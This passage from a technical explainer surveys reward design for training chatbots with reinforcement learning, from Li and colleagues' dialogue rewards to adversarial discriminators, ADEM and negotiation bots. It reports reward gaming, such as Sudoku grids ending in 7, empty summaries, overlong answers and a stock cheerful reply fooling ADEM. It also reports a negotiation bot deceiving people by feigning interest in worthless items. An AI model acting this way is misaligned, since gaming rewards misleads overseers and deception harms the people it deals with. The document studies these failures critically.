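The message is fixed when the chatbot replies, so log p(m) is a constant. The backward term therefore ranks replies by how much more likely they are after this message than in general. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 10% of replies to "How old are you?" and 10% of all replies. The ratio of the two shares is 1, and its natural logarithm is 0. If "I'm 16" makes up 1% of replies to that question but only 0.01% of all replies, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6.

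The forward term can work against the backward term, because it is the same log-probability that favoured dull replies. In the subtitle-trained network of 2015, "I don't know" scored 0.85 higher than "Twenty-five" as an answer to "How old are you?", so the backward term would have to favour "Twenty-five" by more than that to reverse the ranking. The forward term still helps fluency because, like a KL penalty, it lowers the reward for replies to which the supervised model assigns low probability. However, it doesn't give the policy a reason to keep its replies varied, as a KL penalty does.

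The complete reward for a turn is

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The paper doesn't explain the choice of weights.

### From film subtitles to self-play

The network first learned to predict each line from the two before it, using ordinary likelihood training on about 80 million examples from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles.

A chatbot in this state gives so many dull replies that self-play would offer it little variety to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore first trained it with REINFORCE on single replies, with the mutual-information score as the only reward. They used a learned baseline and, as in MIXER, moved gradually from recorded words to sampled ones.

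Two copies of the model then started talking to each other. Each conversation opened with a message from the subtitles, and the two agents took turns replying. A message like "why?" gives an agent little to respond to, so Li and colleagues took 10 million messages and kept the 800,000 that were least likely to get "I don't know what you are talking about" as a reply. Conversations lasted two turns at first and later up to five, with five candidate replies at each turn. They stopped at five turns to limit computation, since following every candidate that far would already produce 3,125 conversations.

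The gradient estimate for a conversation of T turns is

∇J ≈ [∇log p(a₁) + … + ∇log p(a_T)] × [R₁ + … + R_T]

where p(aᵢ) is the policy's probability of turn i given the two turns before it, and Rᵢ is the reward for that turn. The update multiplies every turn's gradient by the reward of the whole conversation. Suppose that five turns earn 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, because the fourth was "I don't know what you are talking about" and the conversation never recovered. The total is 3, so training reinforces the fourth turn with the same factor as the first.

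Crediting each turn only with the rewards from that point on, as Williams suggested, would give factors of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Both versions give the same gradient on average. A turn cannot affect the rewards that came before it, so those rewards cancel out, as a baseline would. But they usually add noise, and the formula in the paper has no baseline to reduce it.

### Longer conversations, similar replies

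Li and colleagues compared the resulting model with the supervised model and with a mutual-information model. They let each model talk to itself from 1,000 opening messages, for fewer than eight turns, and counted the turns until the conversation broke down. They also measured diversity by dividing the number of different words or word pairs by the total number of words, and calculated BLEU on 2,500 recorded exchanges.

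| Measure | Supervised | Mutual information | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns before breakdown | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Diversity of words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Diversity of word pairs | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

Crowdworkers then compared the reinforcement-learning model with the mutual-information model. They judged 500 items for each question about single replies, and 200 simulated five-turn conversations. Three crowdworkers judged each item.

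| Question | Reinforcement learning preferred | Mutual information preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to respond to? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Single replies hardly improved, which Li and colleagues expected because they had trained for long-term reward. Whole conversations improved a lot, but BLEU would have ranked the mutual-information model first.

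The 72% figure is the best evidence that the rewards helped, because the rewards were not based on human preferences. But the judges were reading conversations between two chatbots. The mutual-information model lasted only 3.4 turns on average, so many of its five-turn conversations had probably broken down before the end, and a model could win just by avoiding a breakdown. The paper has no test in which people talked to either model.

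The result on ease of answering is closer to a check that training worked, since the judges assessed much the same quality that r₁ is meant to measure. *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Li's doctoral thesis, reproduces their instructions, which promised bonuses to judges whose answers to the same task were consistent. The bonuses may have encouraged judges to rely on an obvious cue, such as a question mark.

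The gains were also modest in absolute terms. Li introduced one sample conversation to the audience with "Keep your expectation low" and ended it with "Survive 4 turns!!" In the conversation, the trained chatbot says it is 16 and asks why the other agent wants to know. The other agent says "I thought you were 12", and the chatbot asks "What made you think so?" The other agent answers "I don't know what you are talking about."

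### Where the formulas fail

The increase to 4.48 turns is weaker evidence than it looks, because conversation length measures almost the same things as two of the three rewards. A simulated conversation ended when an agent gave a dull response from a list of eight phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same agent shared more than 80% of their words. The reward r₁ trains the agents to avoid prompting dull responses, and r₂ trains them to make their consecutive turns different. In an earlier version of the reward, which appears in Li's slides, one term was the number of turns before a dull response.

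Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching phrases against a list misses some dull responses and catches some harmless ones. They argue that similar phrases have similar vectors, which applies to r₁ because it uses the network's probabilities. But the rule for ending a conversation only looks for listed phrases, so a chatbot that replaced "I have no idea" with "How should I know?" might well have its conversations counted as longer.

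They also found a loop that none of the rewards prevented. One agent asks "What's your name?", the other says "Daniel", and the first asks "How old are you?" The second answers "Twelve. What's your name?" The first says it is Daniel too, the second asks its age, and it answers "Twelve. What's your name?" From then on the agents repeat the same three lines in the same order.

The information-flow reward, r₂, compares a turn only with the same agent's previous turn. When two agents alternate through a cycle of three lines, each agent says all three before repeating one. An agent that says "How old are you?" says "Daniel" on its next turn and "Twelve. What's your name?" on the one after. Its consecutive turns always differ, so r₂ never penalizes the repetition. By contrast, two agents that keep saying "See you later" get r₂ = 0 every time.

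Li and colleagues blame the model's short history. The policy's input is only the last two turns, so it has no record of having asked the question before. A repetition penalty covering the whole conversation wouldn't have been enough to prevent the loop, because an agent first repeats one of its own questions on the seventh turn and training conversations stopped after five. The loop doesn't trigger either ending rule, so it would count as a conversation that lasted as long as the test allowed.

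A follow-up, *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (2018), extended self-play to 20 turns. Its reward depended on the likely length and relevance of the conversation after each choice, which the system estimated from ten sampled continuations. This helps with credit assignment because a choice no longer gets credit for what happened before it. The repetition test covered three similar turns in a row and two similar consecutive turns by one agent. The loop would still pass, since no two neighbouring lines are alike and neither agent repeats its previous turn.

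Comparing each turn with everything said earlier can penalize necessary repetition. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) describes a persuasion chatbot whose repetition detector flagged any candidate sentence that overlapped by half or more with an earlier one, including some that turned out to be necessary. The revised rules allow the chatbot to repeat a question that the user hasn't answered, or information that the user has asked for again. They would flag an agent that repeats its question "What's your name?" after hearing "Daniel", but they need a classifier that can tell questions from statements.

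The information-flow formula also rewards irrelevance:

| Cosine between an agent's consecutive turns | −log cos | Contribution to the total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.576 |

Lowering the cosine from 0.9 (a near-repetition) to 0.5 (a moderately similar turn) raises the total reward by about 0.15. Lowering it further to 0.1 (an almost unrelated turn) adds another 0.40. No turn is ever different enough to earn a maximum reward, because r₂ grows without limit as the cosine approaches 0. For a negative cosine, r₂ is undefined.

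Only the coherence reward works against this. Since r₃ has a weight of 0.5, it has to fall by about 0.80 to cancel a gain of 0.40. If the backward term stays the same, changing the subject lowers the total reward only when the words of the reply become, on average, less than about 45% as likely. A digression made up of common phrases could easily stay above that limit. Li and colleagues found that the model sometimes started a less relevant topic, and they attribute this to the trade-off between relevance and repetition. They don't report typical cosines, so it isn't clear how much of the drift came from the steep part of the curve.

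The trained model also tended to end its turns with a question. Of its nine sample replies in the paper, four end with a question, compared with one of the mutual-information model's. Questions keep a conversation going, and Li and colleagues count them as a success. But when asked "What's your full name?", the model replied "What's yours?" without answering.

Such questions probably raise r₁ because they give the other agent something to respond to, and they may not lower the forward part of r₃. That part is an average over words, so adding a stock phrase like "why are you asking?" can even raise it if the phrase is more predictable than the rest of the reply. By 2019, another chatbot had learned to exploit its reward outright by asking questions.

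### Coverage and coherence

Li and colleagues didn't report what happens when r₁ or r₂ is the only reward. In *Learning as Conversation* (2022), Cai, Wan and colleagues made that kind of comparison for a chatbot that teaches people the contents of a short passage. The user cannot see the passage, so the chatbot has to both bring up the information and answer questions.

One of their rewards measures coverage, meaning how much a new turn u adds to the overlap between the conversation so far, H, and the passage, P:

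R_cov = ROUGE-1(P, H + u) − ROUGE-1(P, H)

ROUGE-1 here combines precision and recall. Repeating something the chatbot has already said adds little, so this reward also discourages repetition. The other reward, R_coh, is the probability that a separate network gives to the turn being a coherent response. That network learned to distinguish the real next reply in a conversation from replies that came later in the same conversation, and it was right 82.1% of the time on test data. The combined reward is

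R = β R_cov + (1 − β) R_coh, with β = 0.7

The teacher chatbot first learned from recorded conversations and then practised on a simulated student, which stayed unchanged throughout. Cai and colleagues used the self-critical baseline. They alternated one batch of reinforcement learning with three batches of likelihood training, because training on the reward alone would have led to ungrammatical sentences. They trained three versions, one on each reward and one on both.

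To test them, 24 people chatted with all the versions without seeing the passages. Afterwards they read five sentences from the passage, each with an important name or other item missing, and judged whether the conversation supplied it. They also rated coherence from 1 to 3 and overall quality from 0 to 3. These are the results for news articles:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Coherence according to the network | Coherence according to people | Missing items recovered | Overall quality |
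|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.9 | 0.52 | 2.28 | 28.1% | 1.87 |
| Coverage reward | 81.5 | 0.25 | 2.14 | 58.6% | 2.37 |
| Coherence reward | 30.5 | 0.85 | 2.40 | 40.2% | 1.93 |
| Both rewards | 65.8 | 0.60 | 2.57 | 52.5% | 2.53 |

When coverage was the only reward, the chatbot copied sentences from the passage and mostly ignored what the user had said. Its average turn on news articles grew from 16 words to 36. When a user asked what Concorde was famous for, this version answered with the dates of its first flight and its years in service. The version trained only on coherence addressed the question but garbled the fact, saying that Concorde was "famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04". The version trained on both rewards answered that Concorde could fly at more than twice the speed of sound.

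The combination thus kept most of the extra information, and people rated its conversations about news the most coherent. Results on the other two sets of passages were less clear. On Wikipedia passages, people found the coherence-only version more coherent than the combined one and rated the two almost equally on overall quality (2.34 and 2.37). On abstracts of research papers, people rated the coverage-only version slightly more coherent than the one without reinforcement learning (1.73 and 1.58), although the network's score had fallen by half.

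Each human rating is based on about 32 conversations. Ratings from evaluators who discussed the same passage had a correlation of only 0.16, partly because the evaluators typed different things. The overall quality score also favours a balanced chatbot by design, since evaluators started at 3 and took off one point if the chatbot was uninformative, one if it was incoherent and one if it was hard to read.

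Combining the rewards did not improve qualities that neither of them measures. In one practice conversation, the simulated student asked the model trained on both rewards what Chinese farmers grow. The model listed "a variety of crops, including chicken, fish, fruits, and vegetables", though the passage doesn't name any crops. The coherence network had learned to recognise replies that fit a given point in a conversation, and a false answer can still fit.

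*Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes* (2021) reports a similar problem. A chatbot rewarded only for getting a particular kind of response from its partner produced replies without regard to what the partner had said. The remedy was again an extra reward, which kept the chatbot's probabilities close to GPT-2's.

### Adding more rules

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that using more than two rewards would work better than using two. In its experiments, a small language model scored the replies, and training produced overlong replies, unnecessary clarifying questions and word-for-word repetition of recent turns. Better filters and a reward based on length prevented some of the simpler tricks but led to new ones.

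Baldo and colleagues let the list grow during training, and their second language model wrote 20 penalties in the 200-step counselling run. Without the penalties, more than 90% of the final replies showed at least one of the 20 penalised habits. One habit was stacking several questions in one reply, which they say needn't harm a counselling session if it happens once but becomes a problem when it appears everywhere. A formula like Li and colleagues' scores one conversation at a time, so it cannot detect that the chatbot ends every conversation the same way.

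Hand-written rewards still work well for the parts of a conversation that have a checkable answer. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) trains a model to find the earlier turns that matter for its next reply. A program can reward the model for finding those turns and penalize it for picking irrelevant ones because annotators have already marked which turns matter, whereas no such annotation exists for whether a conversation was interesting.

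Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation". The same criticism now applies to rubrics, the written checklists used as rewards for language models. Li and colleagues thought that rewards should ideally come from people. In *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Li adds that human rewards are expensive and hard to collect at scale, and proposes training a network to replace the human evaluator.

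## A classifier of human and machine replies as the reward

A hand-written formula covers only the qualities that somebody thought to list. A neural network can instead learn from examples how human replies differ from machine replies. The examples take almost no effort to label, because every recorded reply counts as human and every reply from the policy counts as machine. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) used the output of such a classifier as the reward.

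The idea borrows from the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell whether a conversation partner is a machine, and from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. With images, training can pass the second network's error back through the pixels into the first. Words are discrete choices, so the error can't pass back through them in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, which needs only the classifier's score.

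### Two networks in alternation

The policy, or generator, reads the previous two turns x and writes a reply y. The classifier, or discriminator, reads the same turns and the reply, and outputs Q, its estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply. The gradient estimate for the generator is

∇J ≈ (Q(x, y) − b(x)) ∇log p(y | x)

where the baseline b is another network's prediction of the reward from the conversation so far. Training runs as follows:

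1. Train the generator by likelihood on film subtitles, and train the discriminator to distinguish its replies from recorded ones.
2. Update the discriminator five times, using recorded replies and new replies from the generator.
3. Sample a reply from the generator, score it with the discriminator and update the generator with REINFORCE.
4. Update the generator by likelihood on the recorded reply to the same message.
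5. Go back to step 2.

A small calculation shows what this reward favours. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and machine replies to "How old are you?" If people give a reply with probability h and the policy gives it with probability p, then people wrote h / (h + p) of all the copies of that reply, and this is the best possible value of Q. The table uses the policy from the earlier example and invented figures for people:

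| Reply | People | Policy | Ideal score | Ideal score if the policy always gives the last reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 10% | 60% | 0.14 | 1 |
| "I'm 16" | 50% | 30% | 0.63 | 1 |
| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | 40% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The dull response gets the lowest score because the policy overuses it, so nobody has to list it as dull beforehand. But the scores are right only for the policy that produced the examples. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the best policy would give the last reply every time. A discriminator retrained on that policy would give "I don't know" a perfect score, and training could swing back towards "I don't know". If the policy matched people exactly, every reply would score 0.5 and the expected gradient would be zero.

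### A reward for every word

Li and colleagues illustrate the credit-assignment problem with a chatbot that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", while the human answers "I am John". The discriminator gives the chatbot's reply a low score, so plain REINFORCE makes all three of its words less likely. But "I" is a good first word, and the human reply starts with it too. Better credit assignment would penalize only "don't" and "know".

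That requires a score for each prefix, meaning the reply up to a given word. A discriminator trained only on whole replies is unreliable on a fragment such as "I don't", so Li and colleagues tried two ways of scoring prefixes.

The first is to let the generator finish the reply five times from the same prefix and average the discriminator's scores. Some completions of "I" will give real names and others will be dull, so its average is middling. Most completions of "I don't" are dull, so its average is low. This method is slow because a 20-word reply needs 100 completions. A batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor, and Li and colleagues had to spread the sampling over eight processors.

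The second way is to train the discriminator on prefixes as well as whole replies. Prefixes of one reply overlap heavily (all of them contain its first word), which led to overfitting, so Li and colleagues drew only one prefix at random from each reply. This version ran much faster than sampling completions, but the discriminator became less accurate, and sampling gave better results when there was time for it.

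### Why the training broke down

Without step 4, training was unstable with either kind of reward. Perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words a model has at each position, rose sharply after a few hours, even though the generator had started from a fluent model.

Li and colleagues blame the reward signal. Suppose a few unlucky updates make the generator's replies worse. The discriminator soon identifies them all as machine-written and scores each at about 0.01. While the baseline is still higher than that, every advantage is negative, so training lowers the probability of whatever the generator samples without favouring any alternative. Once the baseline has also fallen to 0.01, the advantages are close to zero. The low scores show that the sampled replies are bad but not what a good reply would be, and the generator has almost no chance of sampling one by accident.

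Step 4 supplies the missing information. Li and colleagues describe it as giving the human reply a reward of 1, which, with no baseline, produces exactly the gradient of likelihood training. The update makes the human reply more likely even if the generator would never have sampled it, and it doesn't depend on the discriminator. They also proposed a variant that scores the human reply with the discriminator and makes the update only if the score exceeds the baseline. The summariser of Paulus and colleagues needed a similar mixture of policy-gradient and likelihood training to stay readable. Li and colleagues don't report perplexity with and without step 4, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

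### What human judges preferred

Crowdworkers compared the trained model with a mutual-information system, the same kind of baseline used to test the hand-written rewards of 2016. Three judges assessed each of 200 items, and the simulated conversations had three turns.

| Test | Adversarial model preferred | Mutual information preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 62% | 18% | 20% |
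| Conversations | 72% | 10% | 18% |

The hand-written rewards had improved conversations by about as much but had hardly improved single replies. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned reward is more general. The two papers are only loosely comparable because their judges, conversation lengths and training data differed. For the 2017 models, Li and colleagues also removed training replies of fewer than five words and reduced the influence of replies made up of common words, both of which discourage dull replies without any reward.

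Some of the adversarial models' printed replies are clearly better than those of the likelihood-trained model. The likelihood-trained model answers "tell me how long have you had this falling sickness?" with "i'm not a doctor", while the model with per-word rewards answers "A few months, I guess." Other replies are still dull. Both adversarial models reply "i don't think so" when told that somebody probably flushed a pet snake down the toilet, and the plain REINFORCE version answers one message with "i don't know what you're talking about", a phrase from the 2016 list of dull responses.

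The same method brought no clear improvement in preliminary experiments on translation. Li and colleagues suspect that it helps most when many outputs are acceptable and the model's usual output differs greatly from what people write. That fits the calculation above, in which the reward comes entirely from the gap between the two distributions.

### How random sampling fooled the evaluator

A classifier can also grade a finished system. Li and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on human and machine replies and defined adversarial success as one minus the evaluator's accuracy. A system whose replies were indistinguishable from human ones would score 0.5.

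A broken evaluator that guesses at random would also produce a score of 0.5, so they tested theirs on four tasks with known answers. It should be right half the time when both sets of replies are human, or both are machine-written. It should always be right when the supposed machine replies are random lines, or lines that came one turn too late. The evaluator they used was off by 0.193 on average. That is more than the whole range of adversarial success among the systems they tested, apart from random sampling:

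| System | Adversarial success | Machine-versus-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Likelihood, most probable word each time | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood, random sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Adversarial REINFORCE | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial, per-word rewards | 0.098 | 0.952 |

Beam search keeps several partial replies at each step and looks for a highly probable whole reply. The ordinary likelihood-trained model scored best by far when it drew its words at random, but its replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. For example, it answered a line about testing Sammy's response to conditioning with "objects pick objects up objects objects".

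The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that has to distinguish a system's replies from human lines picked at random from other conversations. For random sampling the accuracy is only 0.679, which means that many of its replies resemble human lines unrelated to the message. These replies had the variety of human language, and the evaluator was too poor at judging relevance to penalize them.

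This check is also flawed, because a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to everything would be easy to distinguish from random human lines and would score close to 1. Beam search, which tends to give dull replies, scores 0.942. This score and the rate at which a model fools the evaluator are informative only together, and even the best adversarial model fooled the evaluator less than one time in ten.

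### ADEM, a learned score for replies

A network can also learn to predict people's ratings. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, built an evaluation model called ADEM from 4,104 rated replies to Twitter conversations. Three dialogue systems and human writers supplied the replies, and one person rated each from 1 to 5. ADEM turns the conversation, the recorded reply and the reply under test into vectors c, r and a, and computes

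score = (cᵀMa + rᵀNa − α) / β

Training fits the matrices M and N to the human ratings, while the constants α and β set the initial scale. A reply scores well if its vector, after transformation by M and N, resembles the vectors of the conversation and the recorded reply.

On test replies, ADEM's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.436, compared with 0.120 for BLEU-2. But when Lowe and colleagues left one source of replies out of the training data and tested on that source, the correlation averaged 0.130. The lower figure matters more for reinforcement learning, because as the policy trains, its replies become less and less like those the scorer learned from. Lowe and colleagues also warn that people often rate generic replies highly, since these suit many conversations, and that ADEM would learn the same bias.

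Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, set out to fool it. They used Twitter conversations whose recorded replies had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5:

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Recorded reply | 2.75 |
| Recorded reply with the words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The conversation repeated back as the reply | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

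"Fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the recorded reply in 86.93% of conversations. Nearly all scores lay close to the middle of the scale, which Lowe and colleagues had attributed to the squared-error loss because it heavily penalizes extreme guesses. Sai and colleagues also point to the formula. For a given conversation and recorded reply, the score is linear in the vector a of the reply being scored, so a reply whose vector lies between those of two good replies must get a score between theirs, even if it is nonsense.

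They then searched for bad replies with high scores. They used ADEM's gradient to compute a reply vector that would score between 4.6 and 4.9, then looked for real tweets with similar vectors in a collection of 470,000. The best matches averaged 3.62, and scoring the entire collection found replies that averaged 3.93. Human annotators gave the replies ADEM scored highest an average of 1.9. One of these replies offered something autographed to a person getting over a cold, and ADEM scored it 3.9 while a human scored it 1.

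Sai and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on ADEM, but a policy-gradient method also searches for high-scoring replies. With ADEM as the reward, one cheerful sentence would score highly in almost every conversation.

### Three ways a learned reward goes wrong

ADEM had few training examples and a simple formula. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, tested whether a more accurate scorer would be safe. They used Sudoku, where a program can check the true quality of every output.

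The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, row by row, and has to write the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid. Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. They deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) as valid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in a 7.

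The classifier was right on 99.3% of the test set, but it accepted all 1,000 additional invalid grids that ended in 7. The test set could not reveal this error because it came from the same data and had the same false labels.

A generator trained by likelihood on the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Pang and colleagues then used REINFORCE with a KL penalty to train a generator that started from a likelihood-trained model. Its average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of its grids were valid, but the true share stayed below 15% throughout. About 85% of the grids ended in 7.

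The experiment makes gaming easy, since the classifier never saw a correctly labelled grid ending in 7. Pang and colleagues also chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest proxy reward, and they note that a stronger penalty may give better true results. Even so, one false label in 2,000 examples ruined the generator.

Mislabelled examples are the first of their three causes of reward gaming. The second is an accidental pattern in correctly labelled data. In a set of translations with the errors marked, 98.3% of ellipses were free of error. A translation model rewarded for error-free words learned to put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its sentences, and its BLEU fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", and the model wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

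The third cause is output unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Pang and colleagues rewarded a summariser for being faithful to its source articles, using a classifier whose training data had no summaries shorter than seven tokens. More than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs were empty or one or two tokens long, so they had little or no content that could contradict the source.

These tasks are not dialogue, but the second and third causes apply to any learned reward, including reward models trained on human preferences. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the likelihood-trained model, or repeatedly collecting new human labels on its latest output. They also suggest adding a discriminator like the one Li and colleagues used, as an easy way to filter out obviously unnatural text.

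### What became of adversarial training

Researchers published many text GANs over a few years. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) argued in *Language GANs Falling Short* that these systems had improved the quality of individual sentences by giving up variety. A likelihood-trained model can make the same trade if its temperature, the number that divides the logits before they become probabilities, is lowered. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

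They compared models over a range of temperatures on news text. BLEU-5 measured how far the sentences resembled real news, and Self-BLEU-5 how far they resembled one another, so lower values mean more variety:

| Model | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

SeqGAN, which uses sampled completions much as Li and colleagues did, produced more varied sentences than likelihood training but much worse ones. Across the range of temperatures, likelihood training gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than every GAN tested, even though the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only a sixth as many for likelihood training. The best GANs had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood training beforehand, which suggests that they did well because adversarial training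 changed them little. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, similar to the sharpening Choshen and colleagues saw in translation.

Caccia and colleagues generated sentences without a message to answer and didn't ask people to rate them, so their result doesn't overturn the judges' verdict on the chatbot. It does point to a missing comparison with random sampling at a moderate temperature, since Li and colleagues tested it only at full temperature, where it was incoherent.

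Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, later applied the method to much stronger models and replaced the human replies with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. A smaller model, the student, wrote its own answers, and a discriminator of the same size learned to score the GPT-5-Chat answer higher. The baseline was the average score of eight answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o's ratings of a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1 with adversarial training, and to 50.6 with likelihood training on the same GPT-5-Chat answers. Human annotators preferred the adversarially trained student more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

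In their most useful experiment on reward gaming, Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps, and they report no sign of gaming. But the 14-billion-parameter student's average answer on the main test still grew from 322 tokens to 439, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. A perfect discriminator would have penalized the extra length, so some gaming may have gone undetected, and part of the gain in GPT-4o's ratings may come from the longer answers.

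The two networks also still have to be well matched. When the discriminator wasn't trained before adversarial training began, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, compared with 50.8 with that earlier training and 49.2 with likelihood training alone. Doubling the discriminator's size didn't help either.

A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), keeps earlier student answers as negatives in the discriminator's training, while only new answers update the student. The age example suggests why this could help. If half of the discriminator's machine examples came from the original policy and half from the one that always asks a question, the ideal score for "I don't know" would be 0.25 instead of 1. "I'm 16" would have the highest score, at 0.77, and training would no longer return to the dull reply.

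## Negotiation and task success as the reward

In a negotiation, a program can compute the final deal's value to the chatbot and use that as the reward, so nobody has to judge the replies. This avoids the flaws of overlap scores and classifiers, but the reward measures only what one side gets, not honesty, the other side's patience, or whether the chatbot is still writing English.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

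In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots at Facebook to bargain over five to seven books, hats and balls. Both players see the same items, but each has private values for them that add up to 10. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. The players exchange messages until one of them marks a deal as reached, and then each enters the agreed split separately. If the two entries conflict, both players get zero. They also get zero if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

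In one game there were four books, two hats and a ball. The chatbot valued each hat at 5 and everything else at 0, while its human partner valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. If the chatbot takes the hats and the person takes the rest, the chatbot scores 10 and the person scores 6. This split is Pareto optimal, meaning neither score can rise without lowering the other. If the chatbot took the ball as well, the person would drop to 4 and the chatbot would gain nothing.

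Lewis and colleagues paid crowdworkers to play against each other and collected 5,808 dialogues, averaging 6.6 turns per dialogue and 7.6 words per turn. The workers reached agreement in 80.1% of games and scored 6.0 on average. The researchers then trained a network by maximum likelihood to predict each dialogue from one player's point of view, including the partner's messages and the final split. The network produced fluent English but compromised too readily.

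### REINFORCE on the points won

Two copies of this network then negotiated with each other. One learned with REINFORCE, and the other stayed fixed. After each game, the update multiplied the log-probability gradient of the learner's word at position t by

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is the learner's score, the baseline μ is the running average of past scores, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. The factor γ^(T−t) gives later words more of the credit. In a 50-word dialogue, the first word gets about 8% of the weight of the last. This is a crude answer to the credit-assignment problem, because an opening demand may decide the deal.

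Lewis and colleagues also tested a way of planning that needs no extra training. The chatbot drafts ten possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best average outcome. The table gives the chatbot's average score first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero:

| Chatbot | Against the supervised model | Agreed | Against people | Agreed |
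|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 and 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| REINFORCE | 7.1 and 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| REINFORCE, with planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

REINFORCE made the chatbot much better at beating the model it had practised against, but slightly worse against people. The paper says that reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training in negotiations with humans. Without planning, this is true only for games that ended in a deal, in which the REINFORCE chatbot averaged 6.4 and the supervised chatbot 6.2. In games between a chatbot and a person, the two players' combined score fell from 10.5 with the supervised chatbot to 8.8 with the chatbot that used REINFORCE and planning.

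Nearly 43% of the best-trained model's games against people ended without an agreed deal, although Facebook wrote in its blog post about the work that people sometimes walk away but the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome".

The points measure the deal accurately, but the practice partner, a supervised model, was a poor substitute for a person. The trained chatbots tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the supervised model, but people often preferred zero points to giving in. The chatbot with planning also frustrated human partners by opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came at the end, so Lewis and colleagues suspect that the chatbot had learned to expect no further bargaining after them.

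### Feigned interest in worthless items

In the game with four books, the chatbot first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. It got its maximum of 10 points by giving up four books that were worth nothing to it.

Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this and describe them as learned deception. "No human programmed that behavior!" Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard for its article *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*. The crowdworkers' dialogues had no labels for bluffing either.

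The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how often the supervised model did the same. The printed example also comes from a chatbot that used planning, so it can't show that REINFORCE alone taught the tactic. But the reward creates a clear incentive for it, because the payoff is the same whether a concession is sincere or not, and a player who seems to give something up may get more in return.

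### What happened to the English

Lewis and colleagues kept the partner model fixed because updating both models led them away from human language. They also made one supervised update on the crowdworkers' dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. With both precautions, the model's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Some of that rise may reflect a different strategy rather than worse English.

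Without them, the bots produced messages such as "I can can I I everything else", which Snopes, a fact-checking site, quotes from an early press report. In July 2017 this became a story about frightened researchers shutting the bots down. According to Fortune (2026), the Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language".

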